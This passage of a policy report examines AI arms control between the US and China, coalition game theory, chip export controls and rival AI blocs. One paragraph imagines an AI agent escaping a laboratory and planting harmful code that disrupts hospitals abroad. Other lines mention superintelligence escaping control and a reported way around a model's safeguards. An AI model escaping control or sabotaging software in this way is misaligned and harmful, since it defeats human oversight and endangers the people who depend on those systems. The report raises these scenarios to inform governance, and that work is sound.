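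Scher and colleagues propose that the United States and China form a council that acts only by unanimous agreement, with other countries joining later. They estimate that an American pause alone would gain about six months before a Chinese company caught up, and that a pact between the two countries would gain perhaps a couple of years if nobody enforced it elsewhere. They propose offering other states security and access to AI infrastructure if they join, and imposing sanctions on those that refuse.

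If a member had credible evidence that someone was trying to build superintelligence, it could restrict trade, freeze assets or appeal to the UN Security Council. MIRI's *Summary* (2026) explains that members could also launch cyber or military attacks on the facilities, but only in an emergency or after other methods had failed. They would have to limit the damage, explain their reasons publicly and stop once the work stopped. These rules might restrain the use of force against a smaller country. They would be less effective if the United States or China cheated, because either could block a council decision against itself, and the other would have to rely on its own power. The treaty would then work much like the deterrence by sabotage that Hendrycks and colleagues describe.

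A member could withdraw with 12 months' notice, and the others could use that time to make sure it didn't keep the means to build superintelligence. A government that wanted to leave in order to race would therefore have little reason to wait out the notice period.

Plan A aims to slow AI progress rather than halt it, so that superintelligence arrives in 2040 instead of 2030. *Total research transparency would be nice*, a forum post, describes it as fundamentally an arms control deal. According to *Introducing Plan A* (2026), an essay by one of the scenario's contributors, the two governments would find almost all existing AI chips and move them to data centres that each could inspect. They would then raise a shared limit on capability at the same pace. In the mid-2030s, they would pause when AI systems matched the most gifted humans and use those systems to work out how to make superintelligence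 safe.

The two plans disagree about how long restraint can last. Scher and colleagues want a halt that could continue for decades, because five years might be too short to make superintelligence safe. According to Plan A, a deal that long would probably collapse first. Plan A also assumes that each side might hide 1.5% of its chips, and calculates that a secret project using them would take more than a decade to produce a decisive advantage. Scher and colleagues could be right about the safety work and Plan A about the deal, in which case a treaty might collapse before the work was complete.

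Amodei's plan is more modest. He hopes to gain an extra year or two before models reach critical levels of capability, according to The Indian Express' *Anthropic co-founder’s 3 steps to pace AI development*. Companies would first give evaluators the same kind of access as employees. Companies in democracies would then agree on safety standards and limits on the speed of progress, and their governments would try to coordinate with authoritarian ones. Amodei (2026), in *We Must Pace the Frontier*, says he changed his mind over the preceding months, partly because AI had been advancing drastically faster since the summer.

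The employees ask for less. Their letter, quoted in Fortune (2026), says the world "lacks the technical and governance tools to deliberately pace frontier-wide progress" and asks the US government to support an international effort to build them. Zvi, in *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter*, points out that this is a request to prepare for coordination, not to slow down now. The number of signatures therefore measures support for having the option to slow down, which people may want even if they disagree about when to use it.

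### The case for acting early

Governments usually negotiate limits on weapons they can already see. Shaw, Herzog and Potter argue in *Anticipatory Arms Control for the AI Age* (2026) that leading AI laboratories can change global security faster than states and international organisations can design regulations. A company's decision whether and how to release a model can directly affect the danger from weapons of mass destruction. If governments began to negotiate a treaty only after such a release, it could come too late.

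Scher and colleagues add that nobody can reliably predict how much training will make a system dangerous. Once a dangerous system exists, a treaty has to control everyone who runs it as well as everyone who trains a new one. Waiting also lets more chips spread, including to secret government sites.

Fujimoto and Benz (2026), in *AI Researchers Must Help Lead Arms Control to Mitigate Military AI Risks*, are more cautious about timing. They observe that countries are still working out what they want from AI in national security, so the time for arms control "may not be now". They suggest starting with confidence-building measures, which reduce risk through openness and cooperation without imposing limits. This is compatible with the draft treaty, whose staged version begins with a joint promise not to use AI against critical infrastructure and only later limits training. The risk is that governments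 will stop at the first stage, since they give up very little by making that promise.

### Limits between unequal rivals

The nuclear comparison also provides an argument against the proposals, because limits are easier to accept when each side gives up about as much as the other. Fujimoto and Benz recall that the United States was well ahead of the Soviet Union in the 1940s and 1950s, and enlarged its stockpile to stay ahead. Much of the gap had closed by the early 1960s. The major treaties came later, when neither side could expect to win a nuclear war and their attempts to gain an advantage had made both less secure.

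The United States and China are less evenly matched in AI. The Korea Times' *AI race needs a brake pedal* (2026), an opinion piece, gives the United States roughly 75% of the world's AI computing capacity and China 15%. If the American government expected that lead to bring a lasting monopoly, it would give up far more than China by stopping. China would have little reason to sign a treaty that kept it in second place.

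Friedman raises this objection to Plan A in *AI 2040 Mistakes Technical Legibility for Political Feasibility*. The plan would give China access to algorithms and time to catch up, so it would appeal to Beijing but probably be unacceptable to Washington. Beijing would see a deal that preserved a decisive American lead as containment. Amodei's proposal has the second problem because it would keep restricting China's access to advanced chips, and the *Global Times* reacted much as Friedman's argument would predict.

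One reply is that the two countries are already equally vulnerable despite their different capabilities, because a superintelligence that escaped control would threaten both, whoever built it. In a letter to a newspaper, *Anthropic CEO’s China framing may spook the West out of AI cooperation*, Falcucci recommends basing talks on this shared vulnerability, as the Cold War arms talks did, instead of emphasising the danger from China. Abecassis, who co-wrote the draft treaty, compares it to a defensive military coalition and cites former enemies who joined forces against an urgent threat.

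This reply works only if both governments believe the threat is real. Nuclear tests showed American and Soviet leaders what the weapons could do, whereas experts still disagree about whether people could control a superintelligence. A leader who doubted the danger would see a treaty mainly as giving up a lead.

The reply in *Introducing Plan A* relies more on self-interest. China is behind, so it would gain from an enforced tie, while the United States could slow down without being overtaken. The United States might also give up less than its share of computing suggests, if Chinese companies really are only about six months behind. It would still own more chips under either plan, so it would probably restart with an advantage if the deal collapsed. That makes a treaty safer for the United States, but it also gives China a reason to worry that the United States would withdraw.

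### Private companies and cheap copies

Governments built the first nuclear weapons, but private companies lead the development of AI. Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026) describes their position as a prisoner's dilemma, in which no laboratory can slow down alone without losing ground to its rivals. The companies can't easily solve this among themselves. Amodei says that some of the coordination he wants is legally difficult and would need government support, presumably because competition law restricts agreements between rival firms.

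A government can limit its own companies, though. Fortune reports that Anthropic's Fable 5 and Mythos 5 models were unavailable for several weeks because of export controls, and that OpenAI had to delay the full release of GPT-5.6 after officials judged it similarly capable. These cases are good evidence that the US government can hold back a finished model, but weaker evidence that it would stop a company from training one, since that would reduce the country's lead as well as the company's sales.

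A reader commenting on AI Futures Project's announcement doubted that the companies would stay private. The reader argued that if a government believed in superintelligence enough to make a deal with China, it would take over the companies. A takeover would make AI more like nuclear weapons and make a treaty easier to apply. It would also give very few people control of the technology, the domestic danger that Katzke and Futerman describe.

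Copying is a harder problem because a stolen AI model, unlike a stolen warhead, can be duplicated and run on any suitable set of chips. Many developers also publish their models for anyone to download. Scher and colleagues count between 50 and 100 models that had exceeded their proposed training limit by mid-2025. They accept that governments can't stop people from using the published ones, so their treaty would ban only large modifications to them.

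The main answer is to control the chips instead of the software. Training a leading model takes thousands of specialised chips, and MIRI notes that most of them depend on Nvidia to design them, TSMC to make them and ASML to supply TSMC's machines. This is a good answer while training needs so much hardware, but developers keep finding ways to use less. Scher and colleagues cite an estimate that the computation needed to reach a given level of capability falls to a third each year. At that rate, a model that now takes 10²⁴ operations to train would take about 1.2 × 10²² after four years, barely above the level at which monitoring begins. The treaty therefore also restricts research into more efficient training. If the restrictions halved the annual rate of improvement, the same fall would take about eight years.

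## The view that network effects and interdependence make agreement easier

Governments may be tempted to break arms control agreements. Some other agreements need much less policing, because a state gains by joining once enough others have joined and loses by leaving. People who are more hopeful about cooperation argue that common standards become more valuable as they spread, that members of an agreement can reserve benefits for each other, and that countries that share networks also share the damage when something goes wrong. Most of the theory comes from economists and political scientists writing about trade, technology and climate change, so applying it to AI means reasoning by analogy.

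### Standards that gain value as they spread

Katz and Shapiro's *Network Externalities, Competition, and Compatibility* (1985) discusses network effects in consumer products. Their *Systems Competition and Network Effects* (1994) applies the idea to products that people use in combination, such as computers and software.

The same reasoning applies to states. Suppose ten of them are deciding whether to adopt a common standard, and joining is worth 2 times the number of other members, minus 9 for the burden of changing national rules. A state that joins alone loses 9. With four other members it still loses 1, but with five it gains 1, and with all nine it gains 9. It is therefore stable for no state to join and also for all ten to join, because in either case a state that changed its decision alone would be worse off.

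Early members can move the group from one outcome to the other. If five states found the agreement, each has four partners and loses 1. A sixth state would have five partners and gain 1, so it joins. Each founder then also gains 1, and a seventh state would gain 3. Four founders wouldn't be enough, because a fifth state would still lose 1 by joining them. The difficulty is finding five states that will accept a small loss for a while, or six that will sign on the same day.

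A state's decision also depends on how many others it expects to join. If it thinks each of the other nine is as likely to join as not, it expects 4.5 partners and would just break even by joining. It would join if it were slightly more optimistic and stay out if it were slightly less.

In conference slides published by the Chair Energy and Prosperity (2022), the economist Scott Barrett makes a similar point about countries deciding whether to switch to a new technology. Switching can be best for everyone and stable once everyone has done it, but it can leave a country much worse off if few others switch. If the payoffs from switching are lower, the decision becomes a prisoner's dilemma, so a network effect has to be fairly strong to solve the problem.

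Shared tests for AI models could have a network effect of this kind. A developer that wants to sell a model in ten countries might have to pass ten different tests. If the countries accepted each other's results, it would need to pass only one. Each country that joined would open another market to developers in the other countries and give their regulators another source of test results.

The agreed test might still be poor. *Competing Technologies, Increasing Returns, and Lock-In by Historical Events* (Arthur, 1989) shows that chance events can lock an economy into a technology that isn't necessarily the most efficient, and that ordinary taxes and subsidies can't easily dislodge it. A test that a few large markets adopted hastily could spread in the same way, even if it missed the most dangerous behaviour. AI changes quickly, so members would need a procedure for revising the test together.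 A country that improved its test alone would lose some of the benefit of a common one.

States could also divide between two standards. If the ten states in the example split into two groups of five, each state would have four partners and lose 1, which is worse than having no standard. Any state could gain 2 by moving to the other group, so the split should not last. But if the groups had formed around rival powers, their members might not feel free to move.

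### Benefits reserved for members

Restraint that protects everyone creates a different problem, because a state that contributes nothing still gets the protection. Suppose that when one of ten states shows restraint, it loses 3 and all ten, itself included, gain 1. A state that shows restraint alone ends up 2 worse off. If all ten show restraint, each gains 10 and loses 3, for a net gain of 7. But a state that then drops out still gains 9 from the others' restraint and loses nothing, so it does better by 2. This is a prisoner's dilemma with ten players, and economists call a state that drops out a free rider.

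Now suppose members stop trading with outsiders, and an outsider loses 0.5 for each member. A state that stays out still saves 2, but it loses 2 in trade when there are four members and 2.5 when there are five. A state therefore does better by joining once five others are in. If all nine others are in, it gets 7 by joining and 4.5 by staying out.

Full membership and no membership are now both stable. Barrett and Dannenberg (2019), in *Coercive Trade Agreements for Supplying Global Public Goods*, call this a coordination game. In this example the payoffs have the same order as in the trust dilemma: 7 if everyone holds back, 4.5 for being the only outsider, 0 if nobody holds back, and −2 for holding back alone without a trade ban. The trade ban removes the temptation to leave a full agreement, but it doesn't give any state a reason to join first.

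Barrett and Dannenberg build on a proposal by the economist William Nordhaus for a "climate club", whose members would adopt a common carbon tax and put tariffs on imports from non-members. Nordhaus assumed that all countries would agree in advance not to retaliate. Barrett and Dannenberg doubt that countries would keep that promise, since a country that faces a tariff does better by imposing one in return.

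Retaliation makes the agreement harder to start. Suppose each member loses 0.5 in trade for every outsider. A state that joins five others then faces four outsiders and loses 2, which outweighs the 0.5 it would otherwise have gained. Joining is worthwhile only once seven others have joined. The table shows what a state gains or loses by joining, compared with staying out.

| Other members | Common standard | Trade ban | Trade ban with retaliation |
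|---|---|---|---|
| **0** | −9 | −2 | −6.5 |
| **4** | −1 | 0 | −2.5 |
| **5** | 1 | 0.5 | −1.5 |
| **6** | 3 | 1 | −0.5 |
| **7** | 5 | 1.5 | 0.5 |
| **9** | 9 | 2.5 | 2.5 |

In Barrett and Dannenberg's model, retaliation always puts the tipping point above half the number of other countries. A government with no idea what the others will do is therefore safer staying outside the treaty. A treaty can remove the risk of joining with a clause that delays its obligations until enough states have signed. In the example, the threshold would be eight members, so a state that signed early would have no obligations until seven others had signed, and by then it would gain from membership.

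Barrett and Dannenberg tested such rules on students in Germany, who played for money in groups of five. In each of 25 rounds, each player chose between a card that helped the whole group and a card that paid better for the player alone. Groups could also vote for a version of the game that represented a trade penalty. Under one rule, a single vote introduced the penalty, and nobody had to cooperate afterwards. Under the other, the penalty needed three or four votes, depending on the payoffs, and everyone who voted for it had to cooperate.

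When the gains from trade were low, all 20 groups under the single-vote rule tried the penalty, but fewer than half cooperated. Three quarters of the groups under the stricter rule tried it, and they succeeded. Higher gains from trade made the single-vote rule work much better, and 15 of the 19 groups that used it succeeded. Groups under that rule rarely recovered from a failure. The players were students playing for a few euros, which makes them a poor substitute for governments, but the results suggest that a coalition should secure enough members before it threatens outsiders.

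Barrett (2008), in *Climate treaties and the imperative of enforcement*, argues that a trade penalty must be both severe and credible, and that threats usually become less credible as they become more severe. In his example, the United States put tariffs on imported steel in 2002, and the World Trade Organization ruled against them. The European Union prepared tariffs on politically sensitive goods such as Florida citrus fruit, to start less than a year before a US presidential election. President George W. Bush lifted the steel tariffs before the European ones began. Similarly, the Montreal Protocol on the ozone layer threatened outsiders with a trade ban that its members never had to impose.

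Barrett thinks climate change is harder partly because countries disagree about what each should do. If a country thinks an agreement is unfair, it may treat its penalties as an attack and start a trade war. An AI agreement could provoke the same reaction, as Amodei's proposal did in the *Global Times*.

### Access to the European market

The European Union already makes access to its market depend on rules for AI. Its 2024 AI Act applies to companies that sell AI systems in the EU even if they are based elsewhere. *The Brussels Effect and Artificial Intelligence* (2022) examines whether such rules would spread beyond Europe, as EU rules on data privacy and product safety are said to have done. It distinguishes a *de facto* effect, in which firms outside the EU follow the rules voluntarily, from a *de jure* effect, in which other governments adopt similar rules.

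A developer might follow European rules everywhere because maintaining two versions of a product costs more than maintaining one. Suppose a looser version for other markets would cost 2 to maintain. If it would earn 1 more there than the European version, the developer would sell the European version everywhere. If it would earn 5 more, the developer would keep both. This can work without a treaty or other governments joining, as long as the EU's market is too large for companies to give up.

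However, the EU has postponed some of its AI rules for companies. The Washington Examiner's *Europe wrote the AI rulebook Washington is arguing about* (2026) reports that a regulation that took effect on 27 July 2026 moved the obligations for high-risk AI systems from August 2026 to December 2027, or to August 2028 for AI built into regulated products.

American pressure seems to have contributed. In *Is the Brussels Effect Fading?*, the Center for European Policy Analysis describes a "Washington Pull" towards looser rules. After the European Commission proposed the delay, US Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick told European officials that it didn't go far enough, and that any relief from American steel and aluminium tariffs would depend on further changes to digital rules. This resembles the retaliation in Barrett and Dannenberg's model, in that the United States can make it expensive for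 the EU to exclude American companies from its market.

Observers disagree about how much the delay matters. The Polish Institute of International Affairs, in *The Omnibus AI package weakens EU artificial intelligence regulation*, argues that the delay damages the EU's position as a global standard-setter. Verfassungsblog's *A Frozen Clock and a Frozen Problem* (2026) calls the changes more cosmetic than real and says that the EU has mainly given itself more time. If the obligations start in December 2027, companies that sell in Europe will still have to prepare for them. But the EU has shown that it will move a deadline under pressure, which gives companies a reason to wait and lobby for another delay.

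Even if the EU AI Act's rules spread, they may not make AI safer. The Brussels Times' *Is the EU AI Act reviving the Brussels Effect?* (2026) says that "influence is not the same as impact" and proposes judging the Act by whether people can tell when AI is being used, challenge harmful outcomes and hold someone accountable.

Control over market access also gives regulators little influence over AI systems that are not for sale. A company could train a powerful model for its own research, or for its government's armed forces, without offering it to European customers. The threat of exclusion from the market is therefore least likely to affect the models that matter most in an arms race.

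### Access to chips

Control over the supply of chips could give a coalition more influence over training itself. The most advanced chips depend on a few suppliers in the United States, Taiwan and the Netherlands, whose governments could agree to supply only countries that accept inspections. A country that imports all its AI chips would have a strong reason to join, even if it doubted that superintelligence was dangerous. The draft treaty by Scher and colleagues relies partly on this incentive, offering signatories access to AI infrastructure.

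The offer would be less persuasive to China. It already makes AI chips, though at a higher cost, so being cut off would slow Chinese developers but not stop them. The United States also already restricts China's access to the best chips, so threatening to exclude China would add less pressure than it does in the example. An offer to lift the restrictions in return for inspections might be worth more. The United States would be even harder to exclude, because any chip coalition would depend on American suppliers.

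These differences matter because Barrett and Dannenberg assume identical countries, which they acknowledge as a limitation. In their model, any eight of the ten states in the example would be enough. In AI development, eight states could reach the threshold and still have little effect on the race if the United States and China both stayed out. A large coalition might change what those two governments do, but only if it controlled something they need.

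### Networks that share the damage

Robert Keohane and Joseph Nye developed a broader theory of how ties between countries affect their politics in *Power and Interdependence* (1977). They called one extreme "complex interdependence". Keohane later summarised it as a situation in which many actors besides states take part, there are many issues and none always comes first, and force is not a valuable tool of policy.

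Suppose two governments in this situation quarrel over data rules. Their companies trade with each other, their universities share students, and the governments are also negotiating about air travel and medicines. A break over data could put all of this at risk, so many people in both countries would want a settlement. Threatening an attack would do little to improve either government's position.

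Keohane and Nye contrasted complex interdependence with the Realist model, in which states are the main actors and military security comes first. They thought that different regions and issues fell at different points between the two. The United States and China have many commercial and scientific ties, but both also plan for a possible war over Taiwan. Their relations may therefore be fairly close to complex interdependence on consumer software but much further from it on advanced chips and military AI.

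Accidents could create a common interest even where trust is low. An AI agent, a program that acts on its own to reach a goal, can work through rented servers in several countries and through software that companies use worldwide. If an agent escaped from a laboratory in California and inserted harmful code into a widely used program, it could disrupt a hospital in Shanghai as easily as one in San Francisco. Criminals who used AI to find a flaw in the same program could do similar damage. The Chinese government would want an early warning, and the American government would have a reason to give one, because infected servers in China could be used for further attacks on the United States.

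A country may still lose something by sending a warning. Suppose the sender loses 1 through embarrassment and the receiver gains 5, and each country is equally likely to be the sender next time. Each gains 2 per incident on average if both always send warnings. In any single incident, however, the sender would rather keep quiet, unless the damage was likely to spread back across the border. Reciprocity can help for the reasons Oye gives, because incidents will probably recur and a country that hides one can expect less help with the next. A channel for reporting incidents would make this exchange easier to sustain.

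This is a good argument for sharing warnings and information about defences, but it has limits. An intelligence agency that finds a flaw in common software may prefer to keep it secret and use it for spying. A government that has suffered several accidents may cut its networks off from foreign ones, which would make it safer from the next accident but leave it with one less interest in common with foreign countries.

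### Agreeing on tests and agreeing on limits

Governments can agree more easily on how to test an AI model than on what to do about the result. Two governments could use the same method to measure how well a model finds flaws in software. Both would benefit from being able to compare results, and this network effect makes it easier to agree on a test. But if the agreement also banned models above a certain score, each government would still have a reason to build one, because it could be useful in a conflict with the other.

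Exclusion can remove the gain from cheating if the loss is large enough and other states are likely enough to detect a violation. Suppose a state could gain 3 by secretly training a banned model, but would lose 4.5 in trade if the others found out. Cheating would leave it 1.5 worse off if discovery were certain, but 0.75 better off on average if the chance were even, because the expected loss would be only 2.25. The chance of discovery must be above two thirds for cheating to be a net loss on average.

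The size of the prize matters even more. If racing could bring a decisive advantage worth 100, a trade loss of 4.5 would hardly affect the decision, even if discovery were certain. The winner might also expect the loss to be brief, since it could force the others to trade again. If Ding is right that countries benefit from AI mainly by using it widely, exclusion from trade is a much stronger threat. A state without foreign customers, chips and software would find it harder to spread AI through its own economy, and would lose much of the benefit it was competing for. The case for trade penalties, like the case for racing, therefore depends on whether AI can bring a decisive advantage.

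Fear of a common disaster could also hold states back, but this works best if they know where the danger begins. Barrett (2013), in *Climate treaties and approaching catastrophes*, models countries that must together cut emissions by a certain amount to avoid a catastrophe. If they know the amount and the catastrophe would be bad enough, each country does its share as long as the others do, because falling short would bring on the catastrophe. A treaty then only has to coordinate them. If they don't know the amount, each country's cut lowers the risk only a little, and countries are again tempted to free ride.

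Even when the threshold is known, people need to be able to talk to each other. Barrett discusses an experiment by Milinski and colleagues in which groups of six players started with €40 each and could pay €0, €2 or €4 into a common fund in each of ten rounds. If the fund reached €120, they kept whatever they had left. If it fell short, each player had a 90% chance of losing everything. If everyone had paid €2 every round, each player would have kept €20, whereas paying nothing would have left them with an average of €4. Only half of the ten groups reached the target, and Barrett thinks the others almost certainly failed mainly because the players were not allowed to communicate.

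The United States and China can communicate, but nobody knows which level of AI capability is dangerous. Suppose that a state gains 2 by moving up one level, and that each of ten states would lose 100 if control of AI were lost. If everyone knew that the next level would cause a loss of control, no state would move up. If the danger were equally likely to begin at any of the next hundred levels, moving up would carry a 1% risk, an expected loss of 1 for each state. On average, the state that moved up would gain 1 overall, while the other nine would each lose 1. AI also leaves less room for error than climate change in one respect, because a single developer might cross the threshold for everyone.

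In Barrett's model, countries usually fail to coordinate when the threshold for catastrophe is uncertain, but uncertainty about how bad the catastrophe would be makes little difference. If the same is true of AI, research showing which capabilities come shortly before a loss of control would help an agreement more than further evidence of how bad it would be.

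## The view that interdependence becomes leverage and divides states into blocs

Keohane and Nye are hopeful because a break between closely connected countries hurts both. The political scientists Henry Farrell and Abraham Newman are less hopeful because these connections tend to run through a few central points, and a government that controls one can use it against others with little harm to itself. *The Uses and Abuses of Weaponized Interdependence* (Drezner, 2020) defines this as a condition in which an actor can exploit its position in a network to gain a bargaining advantage. If this view is right, governments will use the supply chains and standards that AI developers share as leverage against each other, and those that feel threatened will build their own networks.

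### Hubs and the states that control them

A network consists of nodes, such as banks or computers, and the links between them. Suppose 100 banks want to send each other payment instructions. They would need 4,950 lines if every pair set up its own, but only 100 if they all connected to one central service. The service would also become more attractive with each bank that joined. In *Weaponized Interdependence*, Farrell and Newman (2019) argue that such savings and network effects lead businesses to create a few dominant hubs, without anyone intending to give governments a weapon. Keohane and Nye had expected networks to have several hubs and to become more even over time.

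Farrell and Newman's main example is SWIFT, the service that banks use to send payment messages across borders. European and American banks founded it in 1973, partly because they feared depending on a rival system that a New York bank was building. Its users grew from about 500 firms in 1977 to about 11,000 in more than 200 countries by 2016. In 1997 the European Commission found that SWIFT had a monopoly and made it open its network more widely. That helped institutions SWIFT had turned away, but it also made more institutions depend on the same hub.

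A government that controls a hub can collect information from the traffic, which Farrell and Newman call the panopticon effect, after Jeremy Bentham's design for a building in which one person could watch everyone else. It can also shut others out, which they call the chokepoint effect.

To use these powers, a government needs legal or physical authority over the hub, or the cooperation of allies who have it. It also needs laws and agencies that can make a company hand over data or refuse a customer. In payment messaging, the United States and its European allies could use both powers as long as they agreed. The United States could watch internet traffic without its allies' consent, but it lacked domestic institutions that could make companies cut off another country. No government has this kind of control over a commodity with many suppliers.

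Threatened states may look for a way around the hub. Before the First World War, Britain had a near monopoly on the communications that international trade relied on, and planned to use it to disrupt its enemies' economies. Germany responded to British control of undersea cables by trying to develop wireless communication.

### Power over the choice of standard

Stephen Krasner's earlier paper, *Global Communications and National Power* (1991), examines who decides what a shared network will look like. Krasner accepts that states need agreements to solve coordination problems. But many different agreements would leave every state better off than no agreement, and states disagree about which to choose. He argues that the distribution of power explains the choice better than the shared problem does.

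The coordination game between standards A and B illustrates this. If both states adopt A, State 1 gets 3 and State 2 gets 2. If both adopt B, the payoffs swap, and if they choose different standards, each gets 0. But if State 1's home market is so large that it gets 2.5 from using A even when State 2 uses B, State 1 prefers A whatever State 2 does. It gets 3 instead of 0 if State 2 adopts A, and 2.5 instead of 2 if State 2 adopts B. State 2 would still get nothing from using B alone, so it has to adopt A too.

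Under this agreement, State 2's payoff rises from 0 to 2 and State 1's from 2.5 to 3. State 2 gains more, but State 1 gets the standard it prefers and ends up with the higher payoff. If State 1 did as well alone as with a common standard, it would have no reason to negotiate. In Krasner's cases, states agreed on how to divide the radio spectrum and on rules for telecommunications, where no state could settle the dispute alone. They reached no agreement on radio broadcasting or on observing other countries from satellites, where power was uneven and states disagreed about basic principles.

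For AI, this suggests that a government gains influence over common tests by winning customers for its country's chips and models before talks on those tests begin. A country that already runs American chips and models will find American tests easier to adopt, and the same applies to Chinese technology and tests.

### Chips and rare earths since 2022

On 7 October 2022 the US Commerce Department's Bureau of Industry and Security restricted exports of advanced chips and chipmaking machines to China. It revised the restrictions a year later in *Implementation of Additional Export Controls* (2023). The United States met both of Farrell and Newman's conditions, because Nvidia is an American company and export law lets the government decide which customers Nvidia may supply. Other parts of the supply chain are abroad, so the bureau extended its controls to more foreign-made products in *Foreign-Produced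 Direct Product Rule Additions, and Refinements to Controls for Advanced Computing* (2024).

Dependence did not restrain the United States at this stage. American companies lost sales, but China had not yet used its strongest means of retaliation. The controls also did not lead China to bargain over AI, because its companies could rent American chips in other countries. In ChinaTalk's *AI Diffusion Export Controls*, a discussion from January 2025, the analyst Dylan Patel said that ByteDance, the Chinese company behind TikTok, was a top customer of several American cloud providers. He added that Malaysia had gained about three gigawatts of data centre capacity in a few years, much of it for Chinese companies. Three gigawatts was roughly Meta's worldwide capacity at the start of 2024.

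The Biden administration tried to close this gap with the AI Diffusion Rule, which sorted importing countries into three tiers. Nvidia objected that the rule risked "squandering America's hard-won technological advantage", according to Semafor's *US announces new controls on artificial intelligence* (2025). The Trump administration announced in May 2025 that it would not enforce the rule.

China has its own chokepoint because it refines most of the world's rare earths, metals used in the magnets of electric motors and guided missiles. In April 2025, during a tariff war, it began requiring export licences for seven of them. In September, the United States extended its trade blacklist to affiliates of the listed companies, and in October China announced much wider rare earth controls. At the end of that month, Trump and Xi agreed on a truce. China suspended its October controls for a year,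 and the Bureau of Industry and Security (2025) suspended the affiliates rule until 9 November 2026. The two governments later extended the truce to 10 January 2027, according to The Straits Times' *Trump, Xi signal closeness in Shenzhen even as trade, tech disputes linger*.

This time, dependence led the two sides to bargain, because each could hurt the other. Suppose each gains 1 by using its chokepoint and loses 4 when the other uses its own. If both use them, each ends up 3 worse off than if neither had. In a single round this is a prisoner's dilemma, but trade continues and either side can retaliate within weeks, so reciprocity can restrain them, as Oye describes. However, the truce covered only the newest measures, so the earlier chip controls and rare-earth licences stayed in force, and neither government accepted any limit on developing AI.

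In January 2026 the Bureau of Industry and Security's *Revision to License Review Policy for Advanced Computing Commodities* (2026) relaxed US controls on selling Nvidia's H200 and less advanced chips to China. Officials began to review applications case by case instead of presuming refusal. Under the conditions in the Federal Register, a seller could ship to China and Macau no more than half as many of a given chip as it shipped to American customers. Buyers had to screen their own customers so that banned companies could not use the chips remotely.

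Few orders followed. US Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent, quoted in The Straits Times' *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says*, described a "paucity of orders" in November as the Chinese tried to build their own chips. He thought they were "probably many years behind", a judgement that supports his government's policy. The low sales seem to show China ending its dependence on US chips. A Chinese company has little reason to plan its data centres around chips that Washington could withhold again.

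But Chinese companies could get American computing power elsewhere. In *US moves to restrict China's remote access to AI chips*, Singh cites an estimate from the Institute for Progress, a US think tank, that remote access could provide a quarter of China's AI computing by the end of 2026 and a third a year later. Singh also reports that Will DePue, a former OpenAI researcher, claims DeepSeek, Moonshot and two other Chinese companies developed their latest models with Nvidia's Blackwell chips, which the United States bars from export to China. A company that can rent better chips in Malaysia does not need H200s in China, so the lack of orders is weak evidence that China no longer needs American technology.

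Even so, the controls have probably helped Chinese chipmakers. According to the Greek outlet InfoCom's *Συμφωνία 29 χωρών για νέο οργανισμό διεθνούς συνεργασίας στην AI* (2026), Nvidia acknowledged in its annual report that its exclusion from China had helped competitors build larger communities of customers and developers. This is a network effect, because each programmer who learns to write software for Huawei's chips makes those chips more useful to the next buyer. Cutting China off can therefore help create an alternative to the American hub.

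On 16 November 2026 the United States acted to limit the use of rented chips by companies from China and certain other countries. Exporters must now obtain a licence before supplying advanced chips to any data centre in the world that gives these companies more than a set amount of computing power. The Vanguard USA's *BIS Rule Targets Remote Access to US AI Chips Abroad* (2026) puts the threshold at about 750 of Nvidia's H100 or H200 chips. Data centres already above it have 90 days to get a licence. The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) also requires licences for most shipments to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand and Brazil, where it sees a higher risk that buyers will pass chips on.

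The new rule uses the panopticon effect as well as the chokepoint. As Legal 500's *‘AI Diffusion’ 2.0* (2026) explains, exporters must find out who uses a data centre and who owns those customers. If the data centre won't disclose this, the bureau will presume that the exporter knew a licence was necessary. The US government can therefore use its control over chips to learn who is renting large amounts of computing power around the world.

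China threatened countermeasures the next day. But when Trump and Xi met in Shenzhen on 19 November, they were friendly, and Beijing's account of the meeting left out the chip restrictions. Bessent had said earlier that month that the United States aimed to "de-risk, not to decouple", according to The Straits Times' *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (2026). The two governments have also set up a Board of Trade to arrange tariff cuts on $30 billion of goods in each direction. Dependence seems to have restrained them enough to preserve the truce, but it didn't stop the United States from tightening its chip restrictions. The tighter restrictions give Chinese companies, especially those that had been renting American chips, another reason to replace them.

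### Access to American models

The US government can also cut off access to finished AI models. On 12 June 2026 it ordered Anthropic to bar all foreign nationals from Fable 5 and Mythos 5, including those who lived in the United States or worked for the company. Anthropic responded by switching both models off for every customer, including Americans, but kept its other models available. National Law Review's *AI Company Anthropic Suspends Access to Claude Fable 5, Claude Mythos 5* (2026) calls the order the first known use of export controls on a particular frontier model for national security reasons.

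The US government was worried that someone had found a way around Fable 5's safeguards. In a statement quoted in *Anthropic disables Fable 5, Mythos 5 after US directive* (Aydoğan Ağlarcı, 2026), Anthropic called the flaws minor and said that other public models could find them too. It received the order at 5.21 on a Friday evening, three days after releasing the models.

The order applied to allies as well as rivals, though it was not coercion in Farrell and Newman's sense, since the government asked nothing of any foreign state. A Japanese bank that had built its software around Fable 5 would have lost access to the model overnight. Chips that a country has already bought usually keep working, whereas a company can immediately withdraw a model that it runs on its own servers. Even friendly governments therefore have a reason to want a second supplier.

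### Rival groupings

The United States and China are both trying to attract partners. The United States has a programme to sell American AI abroad and a separate coalition to protect supply chains, while China has founded an international organisation.

| | Who has joined | What participants receive | Position in late 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| **American SI Exports** | 33 groups of companies | Faster export reviews, access to federal credit and diplomatic help with sales | The Commerce Department has chosen the groups |
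| **Pax Silica** | About 20 members, though only ten signed its latest declaration | Faster handling of trade and, for the United Arab Emirates, of investments in the United States | Members plan five working groups |
| **World AI Cooperation Organization** | 29 founding countries | A place in the organisation | Members signed the founding agreement in July |

The export programme began as the American AI Exports Program and took its present name after the administration adopted the term "super intelligence". Companies form a consortium that offers foreign customers a full package, from chips and data systems to models, security and applications. Mondaq's *Commerce Calls For Proposals For American AI Exports Program* explains that officials presume a package has enough American content if at least 51% of the value of its hardware is American. Foreign companies other than Chinese ones may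 take part. The Commerce Department prefers proposals for countries that might otherwise buy Chinese technology, where an early sale could most influence which standards a country uses.

Stan (2026) reports in *Salesforce joins the American SI Exports list of 33 consortia* that the department had chosen 33 consortia by November, including one with the software company Salesforce. The number of consortia is weak evidence of how many countries have bought the packages. Winter-Levy and Tawil (2026) warn in *It’s Not too Late to Fix the AI Exports Program* that the programme could approve deals that companies would have made anyway, in which case it would add little to American influence.

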